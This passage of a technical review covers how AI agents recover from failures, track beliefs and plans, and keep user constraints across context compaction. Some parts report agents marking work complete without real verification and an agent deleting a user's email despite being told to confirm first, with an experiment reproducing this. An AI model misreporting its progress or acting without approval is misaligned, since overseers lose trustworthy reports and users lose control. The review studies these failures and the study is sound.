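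Removing the log but keeping the key reduced successful recoveries from 300 to 200 out of 300. Xu also reports 170 effects without a final log entry in that version, compared with none in the full system, but this is nearly true by definition without a log.

Part of the protection came from the receiving system's own checks rather than from logs or keys. In a further test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions duplicated every alert and every ticket update but none of the case changes. The receiving system used a *conditional write*, which changed a case only if it was still in its earlier state, so it rejected the repeat. This method could stop an agent from marking an invoice as paid twice, but it wouldn't work for sending an email, which has no earlier state to check.

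The full system handled about 42 operations per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest version, and added about 91 milliseconds to the median operation on Windows. This slowdown would limit a busy payment service, but it matters less to an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. Storage failures were a more serious problem. When Xu made the program fail to save its evidence after an action, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved even though they had taken place.

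The study is a preprint by a single author, who also built the receiver, and all the trials reuse 24 constructed cases. The identical counts on the two machines therefore confirm only that the code behaves consistently, and other systems might not do as well.

### When the model rewrites the request

When a language model retries a call, it writes the call again instead of resending the same bytes as ordinary software does, so "Friendly reminder about invoice 1042" may become "Invoice 1042 is now overdue". *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, lists this among the ways agents differ from the programs that older scheduling methods assume. The model can also invent a new identifier. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before a transfer it had already made. The agent duplicated the transfer under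 a new reference in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without a restore.

Errors of this kind also occur without any planted fault. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs from AppWorld in which an agent's block of code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. The agent usually rewrote the block and ran it again. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to further harm. In 20 of these the agent duplicated an effect, in four it deleted something the user already had, and in six it took a wrong new action, such as ordering a product nobody wanted. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app, so the rate may not apply to other tasks.

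In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked GPT-OSS 20B to label each action with an identifier so that a wrapper could suppress repeats. Harmful continuations fell from six to five, then rose to seven when the wrapper also blocked attempts to bypass it. The model tended to give the same operation a new identifier. They also cite an experiment with a system called Rubicon, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. At that rate, keys chosen by the model would leave about 44 of the 100 duplicates in the example of 10,000 sends.

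Li's agents, by contrast, almost never replaced a key they had already sent. Most were stronger models, and they were resending a single call that was normally still in the context with its key. After compaction, the model can see the key only if the summariser copied it. An agent working from a summary may therefore behave more like the one that rewrites its code, but neither experiment tests this.

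A model may fail to use the correct key even when it can see it. Liu and colleagues gave models the correct key along with one that didn't belong to the operation. When they labeled the wrong key "Candidate recovery key" in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when they labeled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The program can avoid the problem by storing the key and attaching it itself.

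### Three ways to make a key

The program still has to decide which calls count as the same operation.

| Key based on | Misses a repeat when | Blocks a legitimate action when |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The model changes the wording or another detail | Two separate actions have the same arguments |
| Position in the workflow | The agent takes a different route after a restart | A different action occupies the same position |
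| The user's intention | The agent treats an old intention as a new one | The program treats two requests as one |

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends creating an idempotency key by hashing the workflow ID, task type and request body. It warns against using random identifiers or timestamps generated at retry time, because they would give the retry a different key from the original. Hashing works well when code resends a stored request, but if the model rewrites an email before retrying, the request body changes and so does the key.

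A program can leave the email's wording out of the key that identifies repeat calls. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the key is built from selected fields, and by default a repeat within 24 hours gets the stored result of the original call. If those fields were the client and invoice number, a reworded reminder would count as a repeat, but so would an email sent the same afternoon to correct a wrong amount in the first. The protection against duplicates would then return the first email's success message, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the correction had been sent.

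Trofimov and Novikov estimated both errors on their recorded cases. A key would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared arguments. It would also have matched at least 250 actions that the tasks required, across 30 episodes. For example, an agent that had emptied its shopping cart needed to add the same product again for the next order. They didn't run the agents with such keys, so how the agents would have reacted to a blocked call is unknown.

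Durable-execution systems such as Temporal and Restate identify each step by its position in the sequence. According to *LogAct*, they record the result of every step whose outcome could vary, and after a crash they rerun the program, using the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. This assumes that the developer has fixed the order of steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, so step four after a restart may be a different action from step four before it.

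*AgentRewind* (2026) records the model's replies as well as the tool results. On a restart, it returns both from the log up to a chosen point instead of calling the model or the tools again, so the agent reaches that point through the same steps. But a call sent just before the crash has no recorded result, so the program still needs an idempotency key or a query to avoid repeating it.

A key can instead stand for an **intention**, meaning one thing the user wants done, such as "first reminder for invoice 1042". The key stays the same if the model rewrites the email or does the task another way, but a second reminder next week gets a new key. Li recommends that the program keep one key per intention and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry. In the typed record, the program could create the key together with the plan entry, and the agent would refer to the entry by number.

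But a stable key prevents a duplicate only if the repeated intention is recognised as the same one. If a summary presents a sent reminder as work still to do, the agent may create a new plan entry, and the program will give it a new key. A reasonable safeguard is to search the log for earlier actions on the same invoice before sending, and to show the agent any match rather than silently blocking the call. This combines a stable key with a broad comparison of arguments, and still lets the agent send a correction. None of these studies tests the combination.

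Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that the draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each server set a time limit after which it discards them. If a server keeps keys for 24 hours and an agent restarts after a weekend, a retry with the original key could produce a second payment. The program should therefore store the expiry time and, once it has passed, query the request's status instead of retrying.

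Some interfaces for agents don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout service with two interfaces. The ordinary web interface requires a key to change an order, but the interface for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, accepts a purchase without one.

### Undoing a confirmed effect

A compensating action, such as a refund for a duplicate payment, can itself time out or fail, so it needs an idempotency key too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* adds that compensation may not reverse every consequence. In an example by Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It then cancels the trip, but only the hotel refunds the money. The record should still show the flight as confirmed.

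The agent should find out whether an action took effect before it compensates for it, unless, in the case of a payment, the refund service itself checks whether the payment exists. *KedgeFlow* also requires the program to allow for late effects. If the agent requests a refund while the payment is still in a queue, there may be nothing to refund yet, and the payment then goes through.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a program that works through a log of the agent's actions and compensates for them without having the model reason about each one. If the program can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This avoids raising an error for every harmless tool that lacks an undo, but the assumption is false for email. The record should list a sent email as confirmed and irreversible, so that the agent doesn't assume that a completed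 clean-up reversed everything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

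## Keeping inferences tied to their evidence

An agent can query a mail server to check whether an email was sent, but it can't query a server to check an inference such as "the client has forgotten the bill." The agent may need to revise such an inference at any time while using it, so the record has to include the supporting evidence and how strong that support is. Designers have tried storing inferences separately from facts, giving each inference a probability, and linking each inference to its premises.

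### Separate stores for facts and opinions

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe a memory system for conversational agents with four stores, which they call networks.

| Network | What it holds | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| World | Facts about the outside world | Alice works on an AI team at Google |
| Experience | The agent's own actions and recommendations | The agent recommended Yosemite to Alice for hiking |
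| Opinion | Judgements, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1 | Python is better for data science (0.85) |
| Observation | Short profiles of people, companies and other entities | Alice is a software engineer who specialises in machine learning |

The observation network holds entity profiles, which a language model writes by summarising the stored facts about each entity. "Entity summary" is a better name, because the network doesn't hold anything that the environment returned. The experience network is the closest to a set of effect records, but its entries have no status showing whether an action succeeded or was only attempted.

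A language model also does the sorting. It extracts two to five facts from each conversation as short narratives and labels each one as a world fact, an experience or an opinion. Latimer and colleagues chose narratives over single statements so that each entry would make sense without the surrounding conversation. But a narrative can contain several kinds of statement and gets only one label. The model is also prompted to record why each fact matters, including the emotions and motives involved, but not to mark which motives the speaker stated. A narrative such as "The client hasn't paid invoice 1042 because it forgot" combines a ledger entry with a guess. If the model labels it a world fact, the guess goes into the same store as the ledger entry.

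The entity summaries have a similar problem. Their prompt forbids opinions and assumptions, such as "John probably likes his job". Yet it lists "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as a good example, although that is an inference about John's character. Entity summaries have no confidence score, so this inference appears as certain as the name of John's employer.

Hindsight revises different entries in different ways. When a new fact mentions an entity, a background task rewrites the entity's summary. When a new fact bears on an opinion, a language model judges whether it reinforces, weakens or contradicts the opinion, and the program changes the confidence score c by a fixed step α:

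- If the fact reinforces the opinion, c rises by α.
- If it weakens the opinion, c falls by α.
- If it contradicts the opinion, c falls by 2α.

The score stays between 0 and 1. In a published example, an opinion about Python starts at 0.70, rises to 0.85 and then falls to 0.55, which is consistent with a step of 0.15. With that step, two supporting facts in a row would raise the score from 0.70 to 1.0, even if both were weak or the second repeated the first.

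Latimer and colleagues describe the score as strength of conviction. It does not estimate how likely the opinion is to be true. Hindsight gives each agent a profile with settings for scepticism, literalism and empathy, which influence the opinions it forms. In one example, two agents with the same facts about remote work reach opposite conclusions. A score of this kind suits a chat companion with a stable personality better than an agent that handles accounts.

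An opinion's record includes a brief rationale, the time and the entities involved, but no list of the facts behind it. If one of those facts turns out to be wrong, the program has to find the affected opinions by looking for shared entities or similar wording.

### Whether the tests isolate the separation

LongMemEval is a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. In the version used here, each history has about 115,000 tokens spread over some 50 sessions. The open model GPT-OSS 20B answered 39.0% of the questions correctly with the whole history in its context, and 83.6% with Hindsight. On questions that draw on several sessions, its score rose from 21.1% to 79.7%. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between people, Hindsight with the same model scored 83.2%, compared with a reported 75.8% for Memobase, another memory system.

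These results show that the whole system works well, but not that separate stores are the reason. Hindsight also searches its memory in four ways at once (by meaning, keyword, date and links between entries), combines the results, and uses another model to put the most relevant entries first. A small model would probably do much better with a few relevant passages than with 115,000 tokens of chat, even if every passage came from the same store. Latimer and colleagues don't report results for a version that merges the stores but keeps the search unchanged.

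These tests also made little use of the opinion network. Latimer and colleagues gave the agents neutral profiles and set the profiles' influence low, because the benchmarks test factual recall. This was a sensible way to test the search, but the scores therefore provide very little evidence of how the system handles inferences.

Comparisons with other memory systems don't settle the question either. Hindsight scored 91.4% on LongMemEval with Google's Gemini 3 Pro writing the answers. Supermemory, a rival system, scored 85.2% with Gemini 3, which is 31 fewer correct answers. But Supermemory's developers reported that score themselves and used GPT-4o as the judge, while GPT-OSS 120B judged Hindsight's answers. The systems also differ in how they extract and search for facts.

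A direct test would give two agents the same entries and the same search, hide the network labels from one, and count how often each presents an opinion as a fact. It would also need to measure how often the sorting model chooses the wrong network, which Latimer and colleagues don't report. A sorting mistake could do more harm with separate stores than without them, because a guess filed as a world fact has no confidence score and the routine that revises opinions never examines it.

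### How evidence should change a probability

Even if the sorting is right, the agent has to decide how far to trust an inference. Probability theory gives a rule for this, known as Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)

Suppose the invoice agent considers two explanations for the unpaid bill, that the client forgot it or that the client is withholding payment. It starts by treating them as equally likely. It then learns that the client has placed a new order, which 90% of forgetful clients would do but only 30% of those withholding payment. Three days after a reminder, the bill is still unpaid, which would happen with 20% of forgetful clients and 80% of those withholding payment.

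| Evidence | Chance if the client forgot | Chance if it is withholding | Odds that it forgot | Probability that it forgot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| New order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Still unpaid after the reminder | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 to 4 | About 43% |

If the memory had stored "The client forgot: yes" after the new order, the agent could not tell how much contrary evidence it would take to change the answer. It might keep the "yes" even after the other explanation had become more likely. If it switched to "no", that entry would look just as certain, although the odds are still close to even.

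A summary can also make the agent count the same evidence twice. Suppose the summariser writes "The client probably forgot, since it is still ordering." The agent later lists recent orders, finds the same order and treats it as further support. The odds that the client forgot rise from 3:1 to 9:1, so the probability becomes 90% when it should still be 75%. After the unanswered reminder, the agent would still favour the wrong explanation, giving it a probability of 69% instead of 43%.

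The program can prevent double counting by giving each observation an identifier and letting it change a given probability only once. Compaction must preserve the identifier, or the agent can't tell that the order in the summary is the same as the one in the list. Identifiers don't catch every duplicate, because a single order may appear in both an email and the accounting system and be recorded as two observations. Bayes' rule allows the agent to multiply their likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent given each explanation, and two reports of the same order are not.

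### Storing several conclusions at once

A wrong conclusion can stop an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this a self-reinforcing error. In their example, an online service called API X repeatedly times out, and the agent stores "API X failed". It then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the timeouts came from a temporary limit on requests. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both the failure and the request limit as possible explanations and gives each a score.

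An entry in BeliefMem has an attribute (the status of API X), a candidate conclusion (the service has failed) and a score p. The scores for one attribute don't have to add up to 1, because new candidates can appear at any time. A language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports, and rates the strength of that support, Δ, from 0 to 1. A new entry starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support raises the score to

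p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

BeliefMem combines supporting evidence with the *noisy-OR* rule, which treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance of establishing the conclusion. If a conclusion starts at 0.7, a further observation with a strength of 0.7 raises its score to 0.91, and another raises it to 0.97. If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25, and BeliefMem keeps the previous score as history. When the agent searches its memory, it gets up to four candidate conclusions for each attribute, with their scores.

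Liao and colleagues state that these scores are "not calibrated probabilities". Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the conclusions are true, so that about 80% of the conclusions scored at 0.8 are true, for example. These scores come from a language model's own ratings, which may be too high or too low, and BeliefMem's rules distort them further. No new conclusion can start below 0.7, so BeliefMem can't record the guess about the forgetful client at 0.5. The noisy-OR rule would also raise a score from 0.7 to 0.91 if the same observation arrived twice. Entries cite the parts of the conversation they came from, so a program could check for repeats, but the published update rule doesn't include such a check.

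The score drops to 0.25 however much evidence the old conclusion had. If 0.97 were a true probability, contrary evidence as strong as the unanswered reminder would lower it only to about 90%. The fixed drop also means the leading conclusion can change with every observation. If "failed" stands at 0.25 and "rate-limited" at 0.7, one more timeout that supports "failed" with a strength of 0.7 raises "failed" to 0.775 and lowers "rate-limited" to 0.25. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memories for this kind of flipping. BeliefMem keeps the losing explanation visible to the agent, which is an advantage, but its scores can be just as unstable.

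### What the BeliefMem results show

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo and on ALFWorld, the household simulation. For ALFWorld, they built each memory from expert runs and then had an agent attempt 274 new tasks. With 1,500 expert runs in memory, BeliefMem reached an average success rate of 59.9%, compared with 54.0% for the best other memory system and 22.4% for an agent with no memory.

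BeliefMem's lead over the best rival depends on how many expert runs the memory contains. Its success rate was 52.5% with 1,000 runs, 53.3% with 2,000 and 58.7% with 3,000. Liao and colleagues tried six memory sizes on the same test tasks, and the best size did clearly better than the next sizes up and down, so part of the lead could be luck.

They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The LoCoMo figures are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

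| What the agent received | ALFWorld success rate | LoCoMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates with their scores | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates without scores | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely candidate | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On ALFWorld, about three quarters of the difference between the full system and the single-candidate version remained when the scores were hidden. This suggests that keeping the alternatives matters more there than knowing their scores. On LoCoMo the scores mattered more, perhaps because the questions often require choosing between conflicting statements.

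However, the single-candidate version of BeliefMem does not represent ordinary memories well. It scored much lower than Mem0, a widely used system designed to store one conclusion per entry, which reached 39.8% on ALFWorld and 35.2 on LoCoMo in the same tests. The table therefore probably overstates how much an ordinary memory would gain from storing alternatives.

Another experiment comes closer to testing self-reinforcing errors. Liao and colleagues found 102 places in the ALFWorld memory where they could plant a wrong conclusion that ranked high in the search while the right one was missing. They then ran ten updates with a random mix of valid and misleading observations. Afterwards, BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored a single conclusion. But the researchers supplied the corrective observations, whereas the agent in the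 API X example never makes the request that would produce one. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a wrong conclusion stops an agent from gathering the evidence against it. It also measures the order of search results rather than the agent's behaviour.

Liao and colleagues selected 211 LoCoMo questions, each with a single clear answer, to check whether the scores improve with evidence. After enough observations, the true conclusion had the highest score in 87.7% of cases. This is good evidence that the ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. An agent can use such scores to decide which explanation to check first, but it has much less reason to make a payment based on them alone.

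### Beliefs about what the agent hasn't seen

BeliefMem's candidates come from observations the agent has already made. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, studied uncertainty about things the agent has yet to find. They gave agents access to a *world model*, a separate program that tracks the state of the environment. It records where the agent is, what it holds and which places it has searched, much like the tuple Yuan and colleagues used. It also keeps a probability for each place the target object could be.

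In ALFWorld, the world model starts by giving equal probability to every place where the object can appear in the game. If the agent searches a place and the object isn't there, the program sets that place's probability to zero and divides its share among the rest. For example, if a spray bottle could be in any of seven cabinets, each starts at about 14%, and once the agent has ruled one out, the other six rise to about 17% each. The agent can query the world model for the object's likely location without using up a step in the game.

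To test whether the benefit came from this belief or simply from having a tidy record of past observations, Kumar and colleagues built a memory-only version that kept everything the agent had seen. If the agent asked for an object it hadn't found, this version replied only that the object had not yet been observed. They compared it with the version that had beliefs, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The memory-only version did better than an agent without a world model in some settings, and the version with beliefs consistently did better than memory alone.

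The result makes sense for office work too. Suppose the invoice agent needs a signed delivery note that could be in the mailbox, the shared drive, the courier's website or the accounting system. If the note isn't in the mailbox, it is useful for the agent to record that, and if it also records "so it is in one of the other three", it can see where to look next.

But besides uncertainty, the belief in this experiment contained the game's rules about where objects can appear, which an agent couldn't have learnt from its observations. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on its own, it used up all its actions, partly by looking in places where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, the agent got a list of allowed places and found the egg. Part of the advantage may therefore come from knowing the rules, and a fairer comparison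 would give the memory-only agent the same list at the start.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what the probabilities added to the list. They changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others to hold the object. With five allowed places, for example, the most likely one would hold it about half the time. One agent received the places with their probabilities, and another received the same places in random order without them. Both had similar success by the end of their action budgets, but the agent with probabilities succeeded sooner. So when an agent can easily keep searching, a list of the remaining possibilities may be nearly enough.

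The advantage also shrinks with stronger models. Sonnet 4.6 could already complete most tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and beliefs made it only slightly faster. But beliefs helped it considerably in BabyAI, a grid game where the agent sees only the squares in its field of view. Without them, Sonnet 4.6 failed many of the BabyAI tasks.

Kumar and colleagues wrote the world models by hand and made their beliefs accurate, so the experiments show the value of accurate beliefs but not how an agent could form them. In ALFWorld, for example, a search never misses an object that is there, but a search of a shared drive can miss a delivery note because someone gave the file an odd name. If the search misses the note 20% of the time when it is there, an empty result should lower the probability that the note is on the drive from 25% to about 6%, not to zero. A program that set the probability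 to zero would never send the agent to search the drive again.

### Links from conclusions to premises

A probability shows how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, but not which evidence that is. Suppose the agent has reached its figure of 43% for the forgetful client and then learns that the new order came from a different company with a similar name. If the record contains only the number, the agent can't remove the effect of the order. If it also lists the two observations and their ratios, the agent can divide the odds by the order's ratio of 3, which changes them from 3:4 to 1:4 and lowers the probability to 20%.

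Programs kept such links long before language models. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the method to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, an independent module that maintains a problem-solving program's beliefs.

The problem solver draws the conclusions, and the module stores the reasons for them. Each reason, called a *justification*, lists the premises that together support a conclusion. The program accepts a conclusion, or counts it as "in", as long as all the premises in at least one of its justifications are in. If the program stops accepting a premise, the module follows the links to everything that depends on it and checks each conclusion again. A conclusion stays in if it has another justification whose premises are all in. For example, "This client pays late" might rest on invoice 1042 and separately on an older invoice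 that the client paid six weeks late. If the evidence about invoice 1042 turns out to be wrong, the older invoice still supports the conclusion.

A conclusion that goes out has lost its support but may still be true, so the agent should treat the question as open. The module also has to prevent circular support, where two conclusions stay in only because each justifies the other. A guess copied from one summary to the next can gain support in the same way, so the links should lead back to the original observations.

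The name "truth maintenance" is misleading because the module tracks reasons and can't check whether a premise is true. Doyle (1983) himself later called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name". If a ledger contains a wrong amount, every conclusion drawn from that amount can have a valid chain of justifications and still be wrong. The record of what the ledger listed at a given time is still true, so the agent has to retract only the conclusions.

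Links between conclusions and their premises are harder to get right when a language model draws the conclusions. A rule-based program can record exactly which premises a rule used, but a language model's conclusion may depend on anything in its context, and the premises the model cites afterwards may not be the ones that influenced it. If the model leaves out a premise, the conclusion will stay in the record when that premise no longer holds. Citing too many premises will make the agent keep reconsidering conclusions that are still sound. Software can check that each cited entry exists and is current, but a person or another model has to judge whether the entry supports the conclusion.

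### Repairing the belief after the email has gone

In this invented example, the invoice agent has sent a reminder and plans to phone the client. At 10:00 the bank announces that it hasn't sent any payment data to the accounting system since Friday.

| No. | Kind | Content | Depends on | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | The ledger listed invoice 1042 as unpaid at 09:02 | – | Unchanged |
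| 2 | Inference | The ledger is up to date | – | Withdrawn |
| 3 | Inference | The client hasn't paid | 1, 2 | Reopened |
| 4 | Inference | The client forgot the invoice | 3 | Reopened |
| 5 | Plan entry | Phone the client on Tuesday | 4 | On hold |
| 6 | Effect record | The mail server accepted a reminder at 09:04 | – | Unchanged |

The announcement contradicts entry 2, so the program withdraws that entry and reopens entries 3 and 4. The agent postpones the call, checks the bank account and finds that the client paid on Monday. It can now withdraw both inferences and cancel the call. If the record had contained only "The client forgot the invoice", nothing would have connected that line to the bank's announcement, and the agent might have phoned a client who had already paid.

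Withdrawing the inferences behind the reminder can't unsend it, so the program leaves entry 6 as it is. The agent can then see that it may owe the client an apology.

If entry 6 also recorded, as history, that the agent sent the reminder because of entry 4, the program could list every side effect of the withdrawn inference and show the agent which clients might need an apology. The program could also use these links before the agent sends anything, to show what the message depends on. The reminder depended on the ledger being up to date, and the agent could have checked the bank account at 09:03.

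## Keeping plans and user instructions apart from events

An agent should withdraw an inference when later evidence makes the inference unlikely. It can drop a plan entry much more freely, for instance if it finds a better way to reach the goal, unless the user asked for that specific action. Summaries often don't show whether the user asked for it.

### What a to-do line can hide

Suppose the invoice agent's summary lists "Phone the client about invoice 1042" as a next step. The line could have any of these origins:

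| Origin | What happened | Who may drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user wrote "Phone them if they haven't paid by Tuesday" | The user |
| The agent's choice of means | The user asked for the money, and the agent decided to phone | The agent |
| The summariser's proposal | Nobody decided anything, and the summariser wrote a plausible next step | The agent, which hasn't yet adopted it |

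If an agent mistakes its own decision to phone a client for a user's request, it may make the call even after the client has promised to pay. If the user did request the call but the agent treats it as its own decision, it may decide that a second email is enough and never phone. To-dos proposed by the summariser are probably common, since Min and Chen's judge could find no source for about two thirds of the to-dos in OpenClaw's summaries.

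To prevent these mistakes, a plan entry needs more fields than the action itself. An invented entry for the phone call might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Phone the client about invoice 1042 |
| Owner | The agent, as a means to the user's request "Chase the late payments" |
| Reason | Three days after the reminder, the invoice is still unpaid |
| Completion test | The phone system shows a connected call, and the agent has noted the client's answer |
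| Drop if | The client pays or disputes the bill, or the user says to stop |

The *owner* is whoever has the right to cancel the entry. The reason lets the agent notice when the plan no longer makes sense, as when the bank's announcement led it to suspend the planned phone call. The agent should record the completion test in the entry before it starts, because afterwards it can choose a test it has already passed. This test covers only the call, and the user's request stays open until the client pays or the user gives up.

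Completed items also have to be removed from the active list. After compaction, Hermes put the to-do list back into the context with the completed items still on it, and 0xbyt4 (2026), a contributor to Hermes, traced an endless loop partly to this. The summary also no longer recorded which files the agent had read, so the agent kept rereading the same files without writing anything. The proposed fix includes a warning on the second read of a file and an error on the third. The error should break the loop, but it could also stop an agent from rereading a file for a good reason.

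### Magentic-One's two ledgers

Some agent systems keep part of this information in a separate record. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a team of agents built at Microsoft on AutoGen, the company's framework for multi-agent programs. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator begins by filling in a *task ledger* with four lists:

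- given or verified facts
- facts to look up, for example on the web
- facts to derive by calculation or reasoning
- educated guesses

It then adds a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to an agent.

The two middle lists are useful because they record what the agent doesn't know. "Has the client paid since Friday?" would go under facts to look up. A summariser with only a "Facts" heading might leave the question out or answer it. The list of guesses lets the model use information from its training without presenting it as established. The first list is less precise because it mixes what the user said with what the agents have checked, so a user's remark that a client always pays late could end up next to a figure from the accounting system.

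At each step the Orchestrator also fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. If the team is looping or stuck, a counter goes up. Once the counter passes 2, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and revises the plan. This rule for dropping a plan is crude, but many to-do lists have none. All the agents then clear their contexts, so the ledger has to serve as a summary from that point.

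Magentic-One's published design has no completion test for individual steps. The Orchestrator, a language model, uses the ledger and the conversation to judge whether the whole request is satisfied. *AgentX* (2025), which compares Magentic-One with other designs, reports that every agent gets the fact sheet and the plan, but agents pass on their reflections on tool outputs rather than their whole context. The Orchestrator may therefore be relying on another agent's account of what happened.

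Removing the ledgers lowered performance by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. But the simpler orchestrator also had no planning, progress tracking or loop detection, and gave the other agents no explicit instructions, so the figure doesn't show how much the separate lists contributed. GAIA questions end in a short text answer, so the result is also weak evidence about repeated emails or payments. When time ran out, the Orchestrator reported its best educated guess. This is sensible on a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but in a setting such as an accounts department, users would want to know that the answer was a guess.

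Later systems have kept the idea. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) builds directly on Magentic-One, and *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, uses a task ledger with four fields: an ID, a description, an owner and a status. The owner is the agent responsible for the work, not necessarily whoever may cancel it. Automated checks ensure that every pending item has an owner. The paper claims that the format prevents agents from using vague language to fabricate progress. It may well prevent the vague language, but an agent can still set a status to "done" when the work isn't finished. Whether the status is reliable depends on who may change it and what evidence they need.

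### A feature list with pass flags

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) addresses this question for software projects. A *harness* is the program that runs the model and supplies its context. Anthropic compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

In the first session, an "initializer" agent sets up the project by writing a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features in JSON, a structured text format. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* points out that the "coding agent" used in later sessions is the same system with different opening instructions. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the initializer listed over 200 features with detailed test steps, such as checking that the "New chat" button opens a fresh conversation. Every feature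 started with its "passes" flag set to false.

The coding agent reads the progress log and the project's version history, chooses one feature, builds it and tests it. According to Seven Mental, a set of notes on the post, the agent may change only the "passes" field and may not delete or edit the test descriptions. It sets the field to true only after an end-to-end test, in which it operates the finished app through a browser as a user would. According to a summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, this is because agents often marked features as complete after narrower tests had passed, even though the features didn't work on the screen.

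Anthropic chose JSON because the models were less likely to rewrite a JSON file than a Markdown one while doing other work. A program could enforce the same rule more reliably by rejecting any edit that changes another field.

The list keeps an agent from losing its place because each item has its own flag, so the agent doesn't have to infer what remains. The invoice agent could keep a similar list of 12 overdue accounts, each marked "reminded: false" until the mail server confirms the email. But a true-or-false flag can't record that an email's outcome is unknown. In the software list, "false" covers both unstarted and half-built features. "True" can also go out of date, since work on feature 80 can break feature 12. A safer entry would store the time of the last successful test and the version of the code it ran on.

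The locked descriptions stop the coding agent from making a test easier, but they record the initializer's interpretation of the user's request. A user who asks for a copy of a website hasn't asked for 200 particular features. If the initializer misread the request, every later session will follow that misreading. Each description should therefore link to the user's words, and the user should be able to change it.

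### Who may mark an item complete

In Anthropic's 2025 design, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic later described a harness with separate planner, generator and evaluator roles. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) considers separating evaluation from generation a main source of the harness's reliability. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Harness Keeps Long‑Running AI Agents on Track* lists two problems the design addresses: models overrate their own output, and they tend to finish early when the context window appears nearly full.

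The second problem, finishing early, may no longer apply to newer models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses it to illustrate how a harness can rely on assumptions that stop being true as models improve. The first problem is harder to dismiss, and a separate evaluator only partly solves it. An evaluator that reads the same mistaken summary as the builder can make the same mistake, so it needs to check the app, the ledger or the sent folder directly.

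A reasonable rule is that the agent may propose that an item is complete, and the program accepts the proposal only with the evidence that the item's test names. The evidence depends on the item:

| Item | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|
| Send a reminder | A confirmed effect record |
| Repair a function | A successful test run after the last change to the code |
| Find out why the client hasn't paid | An observation that states the reason, such as the client's reply |
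| Write a letter the user likes | The user's approval |

A summariser shouldn't be able to mark any of them complete, because it can't run a test or check a mailbox while it writes.

### Constraints lost in compaction

Some user instructions have no completion test. For example, "Show me each email before you send it" applies to every later email, so the agent never finishes it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an instruction a *side constraint*. Removing it doesn't change the task's goal, so an agent can lose a constraint and still seem to be working normally.

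Their inbox experiment follows an incident from February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent running GPT-OSS 120B was asked to suggest which of 460 emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". When its context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced the history, and a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or something similar but never approved a deletion.

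| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

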